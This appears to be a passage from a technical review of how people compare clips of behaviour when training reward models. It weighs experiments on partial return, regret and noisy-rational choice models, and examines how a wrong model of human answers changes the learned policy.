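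The partial return training carried over, while the regret training had no detectable effect. The size of the partial return effect is unclear because the reported accuracy of 86.29% is hard to reconcile with the rest of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' April 2026 revision. A rise of 26 points over nearly 500 answers would have a far smaller p-value than the 0.049 they report. They also write that the untrained control group followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return, which doesn't fit accuracies of 73% and 86%. An accuracy of 66.29% would fit both the p-value and this comparison.

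The comparison with the control group is better evidence of people's natural tendencies than the failed transfer is. The regret model fit the answers of people with no training in regret better than the partial return model fit the answers of people trained in partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training failed because computing regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People's ratings on seven-point scales give this explanation some support. All three differences below are statistically significant.

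| Rating | Trained on partial return | Trained on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of staying focused (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own ability to determine the score (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always agreed) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

But a difficulty rating of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale, so these people don't seem to have been exhausted. Their lower confidence in computing regret is better evidence that the task was hard. There may also have been little room for improvement, because training and testing in the same game had raised regret's accuracy to only 75%, and the control group in the spaceship game was already at 73%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention this possibility and suggest that future training could encourage people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

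### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment left the training alone and changed one sentence on the screen:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

Asking about immediate outcomes raised partial return's accuracy by about 10 points, while asking about decision-making made no clear difference. People may already treat a question about their preference as a question about good driving, or the experiment may have been too small to show an effect. The researchers chose 500 pairs per group because that was enough to detect the effect of showing scores on screen, a much stronger intervention than a new sentence. The partial return result is also uncertain because each group had only nine people. If answers from the same person had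 a correlation of just 0.1, a 10-point difference could plausibly arise by chance.

Even people asked about immediate outcomes looked ahead. The researchers plotted the answers and concluded that the change in state value affected choices in all three groups. A stricter question might have had a larger effect. The team considered asking "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", which describes partial return almost exactly, but voted for a different wording.

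In the older robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only events in the clip. That instruction resembles the question about immediate outcomes but is more explicit, so it may have made partial return fit the contractors' answers better than it would fit other people's.

### A game that separates decisions from prospects

In the first four experiments, the outcome of every move was certain, so regret and change in expected return made the same predictions. The fifth experiment added tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble when the van is far from the destination and a bad one when it is close.

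For example, suppose a van is three cells from its destination, so its best option earns $48. A tunnel next to it, which it can use only once, is equally likely to leave it one cell or nine cells from the destination. Entering the tunnel costs $1 and leads to a position worth either $50 or $42, so the van would earn $45 on average after the cost. Clip A shows the van taking the tunnel and coming out one cell from the destination. Clip B shows it driving one cell closer by road.

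| Clip | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A: takes the tunnel and is lucky | 1 | 3 |
| B: drives one cell closer | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the change-in-expected-return model predicts that 73% of viewers will choose the lucky van, while the regret model predicts that 95% will choose the careful one. People's choices in pairs like this can show whether they judge decisions or prospects, which the 2022 delivery experiment could not show.

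The researchers asked one group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They asked another "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ends up. The control group again chose the path they preferred. Neither new question produced a significant shift toward the model it was meant to favor. With the decision-making question, the regret model's accuracy was lower, although its loss improved slightly.

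The question meant to promote change in expected return did shift answers significantly toward regret. The main text gives p < 0.05 for this effect, but an appendix gives p < 0.01. Perhaps the words "to start with" made people think about planning a route. With ten people per group and several comparisons, the shift could also be a chance difference between the groups.

The control group's answers are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether people judge decisions or prospects when nobody tries to influence them. Change in expected return predicted 67.8% of those answers correctly and regret predicted 65.9%, a difference of fewer than ten answers. The two models make the same prediction when neither clip enters a tunnel, which will often be the case for clips of random moves, so the similar scores don't show that people use both models equally. Accuracy on the pairs where the models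 disagree would be a better test, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report it separately.

### New strategies or a better grasp of the game

The shifts have two plausible explanations. People may be able to adopt different strategies for comparing clips, each described by one preference model. Alternatively, the interventions may teach people more about the game, so they make fewer mistakes and several models fit their answers better. Training took about twice as long as the control procedure, so the trained groups had more practice.

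Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone in the analysis had passed a test on the rules. They also argue that if one group merely understood the game better, both models should predict that group's answers best. Instead, in the experiments with on-screen scores, same-game training and new questions, each model best predicted the answers of the group steered toward it.

This argument holds up well for partial return. In both games, people trained to add up rewards followed the regret model less closely than the control group did, which a better understanding of the game wouldn't cause. They had changed strategy, or were at least following instructions to use a different one.

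The argument is weaker for regret. In the wording experiment, the group asked about decision-making had a slightly lower loss than the control group under both partial return and regret. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded only 1 of the 11 people trained on regret for poor understanding or inattention, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups. If the training had no effect on exclusions, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time, so learning about regret may well have taught people the game. In the tunnel game, the group asked which path they preferred "to start with" had the lowest loss under both models, the pattern the researchers had said would indicate better understanding. Those three extra words can't have taught people much about tunnels, so that group may just have included more careful people.

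These experiments suggest that people take the future into account by default when they compare clips, and that they can switch to adding up rewards when asked. The evidence that people can be steered further toward regret is much weaker, partly because their answers are already closer to it. A claim that one model fits people best therefore has to specify the question they answered and the training they had.

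If designers can influence the strategy, they also have to decide which one they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different models. In the lottery example, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

Encouraging people to judge by ideal decisions can also backfire. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a viewer who judges by regret should prefer it. A program trained on that preference may drive imperfectly and go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues argue that viewers should instead judge by what the program will be able to do after training. In their simulations, beliefs close to the program's ability after training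 usually led to the best policies.

### When people know they are training an AI

People's answers may also depend on how they think their answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

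WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each and payouts of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing this after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything. Kool cautioned that participants may not have been trying to make AI fairer, since the researchers hadn't asked about their motives.

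Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) studied those motives in three more experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would earn them money twice, first immediately and again when the AI accepted their own unfair offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But rejecting an unfair offer could be a deliberate choice by someone who cares more about fairness than about a few dollars.

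These participants made decisions about their own money rather than comparing clips, so the results don't favor any of the preference models. But they show that telling people about the training can change their behavior even when the payoffs stay the same. Someone who knows that their votes will train a delivery van might choose the clip they want it to imitate, even if they would rather watch the other one. From those votes, a learner could not easily distinguish a different reward function from a different way of answering.

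### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on how a question is asked, and some researchers now apply survey methods to preference data. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF for language models is a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good behavior, and filter out or merge their disagreements. The data therefore reflect the developers' instructions as well as the raters' preferences. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including *construct validity* (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure).

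The wording experiments are a small example of this problem. A vote for the path with "better immediate outcomes" and a vote for the path that "reflects better decision-making" look identical in a dataset, but they may measure different things. A learner that combines them under one preference model will misinterpret some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them, and note that people can interpret even the same question differently.

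A course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) compares the sources of error in surveys and in labeling. Annotators can influence labels much as interviewers influence survey answers, and the choice of annotators matters as much as the choice of respondents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used online workers in all five of their experiments, and in the wording experiment they excluded 33 of 60 for poor understanding or inattention. Their results therefore describe only people who can pass a test on the rules.

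Little is known about how smaller changes to the screen affect answers. In the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls the design of such interfaces "more of an art than a science." Lambert notes, for example, that users can think a language model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

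## Whether people's errors are random or systematic

Even when the question and the training stay the same, people sometimes choose the clip that a preference model scores lower. The noisy-rational view treats these choices as random errors that become rarer as the gap between the scores grows. If this view is right, a majority should never favor the option with the lower score, and one person's errors shouldn't follow a pattern. Most tests of these predictions have had people choose paths, gambles or written answers, so not every result applies to comparing clips of behavior.

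### Look-alike paths

Boltzmann choice has trouble with near-copies, as the earlier example of a robot passing an obstacle on the left or right showed. Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which divides the usual exponential by a measure of how many similar options there are:

$$P(a, M) \propto \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{b \in M} s(a,b)}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward of path $a$, and $s(a,b)$ is the similarity of paths $a$ and $b$, which decreases as their features differ more. If three paths are identical, the formula divides the value of each by three, so together they count as one option.

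To test the model, Bobu and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that people might prefer one side. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. In the control trial, 40 people chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and its mirror image on the right, with a third path through the obstacle serving as the attention check. Nineteen chose left and 21 chose right. Under Boltzmann choice, the exponentiated rewards of the two paths must then have a ratio of 19 to 21, whatever people's reasons were, so the researchers didn't need to know the rewards themselves.

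The other 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. If all three right-hand paths are equally attractive, Boltzmann choice predicts that 19/(19 + 3 × 21), or 23%, will go left. LESS treats the three as one option and predicts 47.5%, as in the control trial. Of these 37 people, 41% went left.

Bobu and colleagues report that this differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, their test treats the control trial's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction from about 0.01 to about 0.08. People also favored one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicts. The evidence favors LESS, but it is weaker than the published test suggests.

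LESS's similarity correction makes no difference when people choose between two clips. Clip A is as similar to clip B as B is to A, so the similarity terms cancel and LESS becomes the ordinary logistic rule. The correction matters when people pick from several clips or demonstrate a behavior themselves, because a demonstration is a choice from all possible paths.

### Mistakes that people repeat

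Random slips should be independent of each other. If someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row, Boltzmann choice still predicts that they will probably take the best one on the fifth day, as long as the model's estimate of their reward stays fixed. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue that people's mistakes are consistent over time. They assume that a person settles on a policy $\pi$ with probability

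$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a bad habit keeps it. Each action therefore helps to predict what the same person will do next.

They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tested, Boltzmann choice predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes, and predicted nearly as well as a network trained on separate recordings to imitate people.

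This is good evidence that mistakes in play are systematic, though people who choose badly while playing might not make the same mistake when watching a clip. If viewers' mistakes are also systematic, a learner that treats one person's 50 answers as 50 independent observations will be too confident. An experimenter could check by teaching viewers the reward and showing each one several pairs of clips that invite the same mistake. If errors were purely random, a viewer who got one pair wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get the next one wrong.

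### Choosing the safer option

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave people choices between a safe option and a gamble. Their noisy-rational model scores an action by its expected reward. The rival model is cumulative prospect theory, which behavioral economists use to describe choices under risk. It replaces each gain or loss of $x$ points with a perceived value:

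$$\text{gain of } x \;\to\; x^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{loss of } x \;\to\; -\lambda x^{\beta}$$

With $\alpha$ below 1, doubling a prize less than doubles its value. With $\lambda$ above 1, losses count for more than gains. (The exponent $\beta$ is not the rationality coefficient from earlier sections.) In this theory, people also distort probabilities, typically treating rare events as more likely than they are. Kwon and colleagues then apply the usual exponential choice rule, so their model includes both random and systematic errors.

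In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower was worth 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. The noisy-rational model predicts that at least half of people will build the unstable tower, however noisy their choices are. But most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower, and ten people who worked with a real robot chose it in 75% of trials.

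Prospect theory can explain this easily. If someone values each prize at its square root and doesn't distort the probabilities, the stable tower is worth about 4.5 to them and the unstable one about 2.0. At temperature 1, 92% of such people would build the stable tower.

A survey of 30 people about driving found the same tendency. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 fine, and stopping meant a fine for being late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating then had the higher expected reward. When the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option 93% of the time.

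The statistical comparison of the two models is less convincing than these majorities. Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which favors prospect theory because it has more adjustable parameters. They also appear to have run their significance tests on 30 random draws of the fitted parameters instead of on the participants' choices. Neither problem affects the main finding, that most people chose the option with the lower score.

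But the score might leave out things people care about, such as the danger and illegality of running a red light or the annoyance of watching a tower collapse. People may have been choosing noisily according to a reward that includes these things. A learner with a flexible reward function could also account for the curve in these perceived values by learning that 105 points are worth less than five times as much as 20. It could not account for distorted probabilities so easily, because they change how people weigh the same outcomes when the odds change.

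Participants in these experiments also chose their own actions. Viewers who instead compare clips of a robot taking risks might be less cautious because they have nothing to lose, or more cautious because they feel responsible for what the robot learns.

### Peaks and endings

Much of the evidence for the peak–end rule comes from people rating their own experiences, such as holding a hand in cold water. Fredrickson and Kahneman came closer to a viewer's situation by showing people pleasant and unpleasant films of different lengths, and found that length had little effect on the overall ratings. But people rated how the films made them feel, not how well anyone in them behaved.

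None of the clip-comparison experiments in the earlier sections fitted a peak–end or risk-sensitive model to the data. This includes the work on the Preference Transformer, even though that model can give extra weight to remarkable moments.

The delivery game could test this directly. Suppose two vans start in the same cell and make three moves each. The first van crosses brick on its first move and loses $2, $1 and $1. The second crosses brick on its last move and loses $1, $1 and $2. If they finish in cells with equal state values, then partial return, regret and change in expected return all predict an even split. Under the peak–end rule, a viewer averages the worst and last moves, which gives the first van −1.5 and the second −2. At temperature 1, the rule therefore predicts that 62% of viewers will prefer the first van. Longer clips with larger losses would produce a bigger difference.

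### Circular preferences between gambles

Luce's rule allows circular preferences only by chance, and equally often in both directions. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences consistently ran in circles. His experiment used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. In a later version with updated prizes, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. People will have circular preferences if they ignore the small differences in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the two extremes.

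In Tversky's experiment, eight people selected from 18 volunteers chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a person's preferences as circular if they chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person with perfectly orderly preferences can meet this standard.

In their example, a professor always meets a student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her rankings of meeting places A, B and C are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Studying one person at a time avoids mixing the preferences of different people, but it can still mix preferences that the same person has on different days.

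Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used another test. If someone always has some orderly ranking in mind, even one that changes from day to day, their choices must satisfy

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

for every set of three options. The professor just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails, with a total of 1.1, even though their majority choices look orderly.

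Six of Tversky's eight participants failed this test, but chance could easily explain all but one of the failures. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened for circular preferences. Each student chose from three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of results. Only two broke the rule significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly generated patterns that broke the rule, though it might miss subtler ones.

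The case for consistently circular preferences between gambles is weak. *Risky decision making* cites several attempts to replicate Tversky's study that didn't find the pattern he had reported. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but later work cast doubt on the evidence.

This argument defends orderly preferences but not the logistic rule. The professor chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C two-thirds of the time. If she followed the logistic rule, she would therefore choose A over C 80% of the time. She does so 33% of the time, and anyone who knew her timetable could predict this departure from the rule. A person can therefore have orderly preferences at every moment and still depart systematically from noisy-rational choice.

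### Circular preferences between texts

Several recent papers on language models assume that people's preferences between written answers form loops, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that this happens because different qualities matter in different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes it as a hypothesis, by analogy with the board game Stratego, where high-ranking pieces usually beat lower ones but some pieces beat each other in a loop. It suggests that people agree on general quality, such as truthfulness, but that qualities such as brevity can create loops.

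Researchers often don't test this idea on the large datasets that could support it. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human judgments about pairs of long answers, but they tested for circular preferences in language models acting as judges, not in the human raters. Many of the human judgments come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which combine many people's opinions, so a circle in them wouldn't show that any individual had circular preferences.

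Even a language model whose choices form a circle may still have orderly preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such circles as a mixture of several orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues explain the professor's choices. To find out whether human raters have circular preferences between texts, researchers would need the same people to compare each pair among three texts several times.

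### Answers that change after three days

If errors are random, people should sometimes change their minds when they see the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their choices between AI answers after three days, without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The noisy-rational view predicts this pattern, although a difference that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

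A familiar amount of random noise would also produce the overall figure. If a person has an 80% chance of choosing the better answer each time, they will choose the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But someone who has a firm opinion on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest would also repeat their answer 68% of the time. The noisy-rational model would assign this second person a moderate preference on every pair, even though they have none on most pairs.

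Repeated answers also can't reveal a shortcut that people take every time, such as always picking the longer text.

### Swapped answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty workers from the online research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they had to explain their preference. On four of the pairs, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

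This effect, called *choice blindness*, also occurs when people choose between photographs of faces. The reasons people gave show that they hadn't always forgotten their real choice:

| What the person's explanation matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response that replaced it | 21.0% |
| Neither response in particular | 35.5% |
| The person pointed out the swap | 9.0% |

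In about a fifth of cases, people defended the response they had rejected, citing details from it. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any at the time.

Wu concludes that people construct preferences in response to the situation, and that this undermines RLHF's assumption that preferences are stable. The experiment supports this only indirectly. The swaps came after people had chosen, so a failure to notice them doesn't show that the original choice was random or wrong. People may pay little attention to a page they trust. The page showed one response with no label, but professional annotation tools often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

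The workers agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, barely more than if everyone had guessed. This low agreement may be relevant to the quality of the data, and it could reflect noise, different tastes or pairs that were too close to call.

Wu also trained reward models on corrupted labels, and found that which pairs are mislabeled matters as much as how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences left the learned reward largely intact, while reversing them on the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. Logistic noise also causes errors mostly on close pairs, but it reverses at most half of them. Reversing nearly all of them would take a systematic bias, such as choosing the longer text whenever two answers are otherwise similar.

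### Whether ratings reflect preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person in PRISM scored the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One person in PluriHarms rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

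These are extreme cases, and most repeated ratings were fairly close. But in PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person differed by at least 15 points, and in PluriHarms, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points when the two prompts had the same meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of this inconsistency is systematic. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But the scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has plenty. Consistency could then result from giving high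 ratings rather than from better judgment.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their argument, which is that richer noise models already exist. With these models, a learner can estimate how reliable each person is and how hard each item is, and give less weight to unreliable answers. They respond that no single noise model can distinguish a missing preference from one that depends on the wording, and that the two need different remedies. A learner should ignore the score for "Hi there!", but a score that depends on wording may still reveal what someone cares about.

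The reply seems stronger for comparisons of behavior than for ratings of text. A person who scores the same greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may just be using the scale differently, and could still prefer it to a rude response on both days. Comparisons avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are more stable when one option is clearly better. Their argument is therefore a reason to check for missing preferences rather than assume they are common in every dataset.

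### How much of the error is predictable

Testing one shortcut at a time can't show how many others remain. Researchers can instead train a flexible model on a very large number of choices and see how well it predicts new ones. If it does much better than the noisy-rational model, some of what looked like noise was systematic. If it does no better, the remaining errors appear random given the information the model received.

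In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of people's choices between gambles, covering about 10,000 problems. They restricted some of the networks to the form of a particular psychological theory. They found that existing theories, including prospect theory, left predictable behavior unexplained. With enough data, the networks that predicted best were ones in which the value of one gamble could depend on what the other offered, which is impossible in a model that gives each option a fixed score.

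Laidlaw and Dragan's imitation network plays a similar role for *Overcooked*. It predicted people's actions far better than Boltzmann choice did, so much of what Boltzmann choice treated as noise was predictable. No dataset of clip comparisons with a taught reward is large enough to do this. Knox and colleagues' 1,812 answers were enough to show that a weighted combination of scores beat regret, but far too few to train a network that could discover unknown shortcuts.

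Fitting a flexible model also can't show whether a predictable choice is an error. Jahan and colleagues found that a simple model with nine features of an answer predicted human preferences about as well as leading language models did, and that coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights. People may value these qualities for their own sake or use them as a quick substitute for checking the facts. Researchers can settle such questions by teaching people a reward, because they then know what people were trying to choose.

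### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The *drift–diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, explains this by assuming that noisy evidence accumulates in a person's mind until it reaches one of two thresholds. In its simplest form, the model gives exactly the logistic choice rule, and it also predicts the average decision time. For a score difference $d$ at temperature 1, this time is

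$$\frac{2}{d}\tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

as a fraction of the time for an evenly matched pair.

| Difference in score | Chance of choosing the higher score | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful when votes reveal little about how far apart two clips' scores are. If the scores differ by 4, there is a 70% chance that 20 people will all choose the same clip. If they differ by 8, all 20 will almost certainly agree, so it is hard to tell the two cases apart from a unanimous vote. But the average decision time is about twice as long when the difference is 4 as when it is 8.

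Response times can also help distinguish random errors from systematic shortcuts. If the reward is known and people choose the worse of two closely matched clips because of random noise, they should take a long time to decide. If they quickly and consistently choose the worse clip, they are probably responding to something that the score leaves out. Some quick answers will come from inattentive people, but those should be split evenly between the clips if the experimenter randomizes the clips' positions.

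Response times also include the time people spend watching the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people took longer to answer when the clips were longer, so researchers would have to compare response times between clips of the same length. They would also have to subtract the viewing time, which is difficult if people decide before the clip ends.

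## Which differences change the learned policy

A learner can use a wrong model of how people answer and still train a program that does what those people want. The van in the first section drove straight to its goal even though the learner had inferred the viewers' rewards incorrectly. The difference between two preference models matters in practice only if assuming the wrong one makes the program behave worse.

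### Mistaking decision quality for reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the learning algorithm models them as adding up rewards. The algorithm can still reproduce their answers exactly by recording each action's optimal advantage as its reward, as an earlier section explained. In 2023, Knox and colleagues studied what happens when a program then maximizes this "reward".

If the learner has recovered the advantages exactly, nothing goes wrong. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and no action has a higher one. The program can therefore never collect more than zero in total, and it can always collect exactly zero by taking the best action every time. Every state then has a value of zero, so looking ahead adds nothing:

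$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The program picks the action with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the person's true reward. The same proof works for any reward function whose maximum in every state is zero, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that exact advantages preserve the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. As with potential shaping, this is because replacing rewards with advantages changes every policy's return from a given state by the same amount.

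Advantages can be easier to learn from than true rewards, because they show immediately whether a move was good. On 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues estimated advantages from 100,000 simulated comparisons and used them as rewards. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm found good policies faster with these estimates than with the true rewards. But a program that took the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, without further training, outperformed every version that used reinforcement learning.

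The guarantee covers only the map on which people gave their answers. Suppose the van has learned a reward of 0 for moving toward the goal and −2 for moving away, and then a new road connects cell 5 to the goal, so that the quickest route from cell 4 takes two moves, through cell 5. If the new road has a learned reward of 0, the van will still take the old four-move route, because its learned reward for moving from cell 4 to cell 5 is still −2. A learner that had recovered the true penalty of 1 point per move could have planned the new route.

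### A bias for or against stopping

Real learners only estimate the advantages, and their estimates can include the undetermined constant discussed earlier. The constant doesn't affect a program that takes the highest-scoring action in each state, because it changes every action's score by the same amount. But if a program adds up the scores across moves, the constant acts as a bonus or penalty for every extra move.

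Adding a ditch next to cell 3 in the van's row shows both effects. Driving into the ditch ends the episode and gives a reward of −6. The best return from cell 3 is −3, so driving into the ditch has an advantage of −6 − (−3) = −3. The table gives the totals for a van in cell 3 that treats the advantages, plus a constant, as rewards.

| Constant added to every move | Drive to the goal | Drive into the ditch | Back up to cell 4 and return | What the van does |
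|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | −5 | −6 | Drives into the ditch |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Drives to the goal |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 2 | Drives back and forth forever |

Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a *loop*. A program that maximizes the total will never let the episode end if some loop has a positive total, and will always end it if every loop has a negative total. Either bias can be harmful, depending on whether the true reward favors ending the task.

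They tested this on 90 grids with at most ten cells each. On 60 of the grids, the best policy eventually ended the episode. On the other 30, every ordinary step earned a point, so the best policy never ended it. For each grid, they simulated regret-based answers with and without noise, used clips of one or two moves, and gave the learner 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared a program that maximized the sum of the estimated advantages with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state.

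The two programs performed differently in only 75 runs, or 7%. In 73 of these, the difference fitted the researchers' hypothesis about loops. In the other two, both programs were near-optimal. A summary table in the paper appears to swap the names of the two programs, which contradicts the reasoning in the text. The hypothesis explains differences well after the fact, but Knox and colleagues don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't rely on it to predict which way a program will err. The 7% figure is also weak evidence about larger tasks, which can have long episodes and have many more loops.

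Including clips in which the episode ends early, as described earlier, also helps here. Once the episode ends, the program stays in an *absorbing state*, where the reward is fixed at zero. If one clip shows the van reaching the goal in one move and the other shows two good moves farther from the goal, viewers who judge by regret should split evenly. With a constant $c$ added to every real move, the totals would be $c$ and $2c$, which are equal only if $c$ is zero.

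On 30 simulated grids, adding such clips greatly improved the policies of programs that used the estimated advantages as rewards. It moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, but not all the way, so some bias for or against stopping remained. Subtracting each state's highest estimate from all the estimates for that state removed the difference between the two programs on all 90 small grids. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it can change the best policy if people were in fact adding up rewards.

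Christiano and colleagues avoided the bias for or against stopping by making all episodes the same length, which may be one reason the summing assumption has worked so well.

### The opposite mistake

If people add up rewards but the learner assumes that they judge by regret, it can abandon a good position for a small immediate gain. Marklund and Van Roy show this with two states, good and bad, and two actions, staying and switching states. They leave one penalty as an arbitrary small number, and the rewards below use 0.1 for it.

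| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stay | −0.1 |
| Good | Move | 0 |
| Bad | Stay | −1 |
| Bad | Move | −1 |

The best policy is to stay in the good state and lose 0.1 points per step. But when viewers who add up rewards compare single steps from the good state, slightly more than half of their answers favor moving. A learner that assumes regret takes this to mean that moving is the better decision overall, so the policy it learns moves to the bad state. It then loses an average of 0.5 points per step if it returns immediately and repeats the cycle, or 1 point per step if it stays there.

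The example works when both clips in a pair start in the same state, but it is weaker if viewers also compare steps from different states. Viewers would then strongly prefer both actions in the good state to both actions in the bad state, but an advantage can't be higher than zero, and each state must have an action whose advantage is zero. With these rewards and all pairs equally common, the best fit gives both actions in the good state an advantage of zero. The learner would then rate staying and moving equally in that state, so its behavior there would depend on how it breaks ties.

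This fits Knox and colleagues' 2022 simulations on 100 maps, in which wrongly assuming partial return did less damage than wrongly assuming regret.

### Which assumptions are safe

Marklund and Van Roy cross three ways of choosing with the same three assumptions. In the table, "yes" means a learner with unlimited data recovers a reward function that matches the person's goals, and "no" means it may not. The learner knows the true map in every case.

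| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs about the map | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table because it includes partial return as a special case and can also represent advantages as rewards. It doesn't help if people judge decisions using a false map. The learned numbers then reflect the best decisions on the map the person imagines, and no learner in the table can correct this without knowing what the person believes. Even when people's beliefs are correct, the "yes" for regret means only that the reward ranks policies correctly on the current map.

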